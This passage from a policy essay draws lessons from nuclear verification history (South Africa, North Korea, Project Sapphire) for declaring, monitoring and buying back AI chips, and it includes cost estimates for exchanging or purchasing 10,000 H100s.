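If the waste actually contained 0.29%, the product would be 11 kilograms larger, almost half the amount needed for a warhead. A tiny error in measuring the waste can therefore hide a dangerous amount, much as small errors in reported production distorted early estimates of CFC banks. The first calculations for South Africa left a discrepancy. After more work, the IAEA concluded in 1993 that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced. This was strong evidence, though not proof, that no uranium was missing.

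North Korea's first declaration, in May 1992, fared much worse. North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from used reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant and sent the dust to laboratories.

Plutonium-241 slowly turns into americium-241, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium already present, so the amount that builds up afterward shows how long ago it happened:

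americium-241 ÷ remaining plutonium-241 = e^(0.0485 × years) − 1

The ratio is about 5% one year after plutonium is separated, 10% after two years and 16% after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only in 1990, samples from 1992 should all have given a ratio of about 10%. Instead, the results pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The samples showed that the declaration was false but not how much plutonium was missing. The IAEA asked to inspect two sites it suspected of holding undeclared waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the treaty. Inspections at that time concentrated on declared sites, and Baker notes that they repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

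The main difference was that South Africa cooperated. It had already given up its weapons and wanted inspectors to believe it, so it opened its records and sites. For chips, the equivalent records would be invoices, electricity bills and logs of computing jobs. If a company declared 8,000 chips but its logs showed a job running on 10,000 at once, the declaration would be incomplete. As with the North Korean samples, inspectors could learn from the log that the declaration was false, but not how many chips were missing in total.

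South Africa's case also suggests that a declaration can work without a full account of past conduct. The treaty required South Africa to declare its nuclear material but not its past weapons. A chip registry could likewise cover only what owners hold now and not how they used it before, which would make declaring safer for owners who had broken earlier rules.

### Why nobody can calculate a success rate

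Case reports can describe a workable procedure or explain a failure, but they can't show how often offers to buy or remove material succeed, because governments announce successes and have good reason to keep refusals secret. The United States, for example, revealed Project Sapphire only after the uranium had reached Tennessee.

Suppose governments made 40 secret offers and 10 succeeded. If the public learned of all 10 successes but only two refusals, the apparent success rate would be 83%, while the true rate would be 25%. Refusals by large countries may also be better known than those by small ones, which would further distort the public record.

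### Exchanging or buying 10,000 chips

The fuel swap for research reactors is the closest match for a chip exchange. In such an exchange, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, owners move their chips to a monitored data center and use them remotely. Many owners need computing power more than they need the chips themselves.

The cost for a company with 10,000 H100s depends heavily on whether the government buys the chips or only moves them. For a purchase, the Supermicro case price of $18,000 per chip is a low estimate, and resale prices of 1.5 to 2 times that amount are a higher one.

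A company that rents out its chips might want even more. If it charged $2 per hour and customers used the chips 80% of the time, it would earn about $140 million a year, or $129 million after electricity. If it expected to run the chips for three more years, they would be worth about $390 million to it, before staff costs and interest.

Moving the chips would cost much less. Four weeks of lost rent would be about $11 million, and transporting 1,250 servers at an assumed $4,000 each would add $5 million. If the monitored data center did not exist yet, constructing 13 megawatts of space at an assumed $10 million per megawatt would add $130 million, although the building would outlast the chips.

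| Option | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Buy at the Supermicro price | $180 million |
| Buy at 1.5 to 2 times that price | $270 million to $360 million |
| Buy from an owner who expects three more years of rent | about $390 million |
| Move to existing monitored space | $16 million |
| Move to newly built monitored space | $146 million |

An exchange is therefore the better offer for most lawful owners, though some would refuse to run confidential work in a building they did not control. It would not attract someone who wanted the chips for secret training. It is also easier to undo than the Russian deal, because an owner could take chips out of a monitored building, while turning reactor fuel back into weapons uranium requires an enrichment plant. Monitoring would have to continue for as long as the chips were useful.

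The nuclear purchases also involved far fewer sellers than a chip buyback would. One Russian company sold the 500 tons, and one Kazakh plant held the 600 kilograms. Chips belong to thousands of private owners, most of whom use them every day. The $17 billion that Russia earned would buy about 940,000 H100s at $18,000 each, which is less than 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

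Time also matters much more for chips than for uranium. Weapons uranium stays usable for far longer than any government program lasts, so the United States could spread its purchase over 20 years. Even Project Sapphire took 14 months from the first approach to the flight. If the price of an H100 halved every 2.5 years, it would lose about 28% of its value in that time, and a 20-year purchase of today's chips would mostly buy obsolete hardware.
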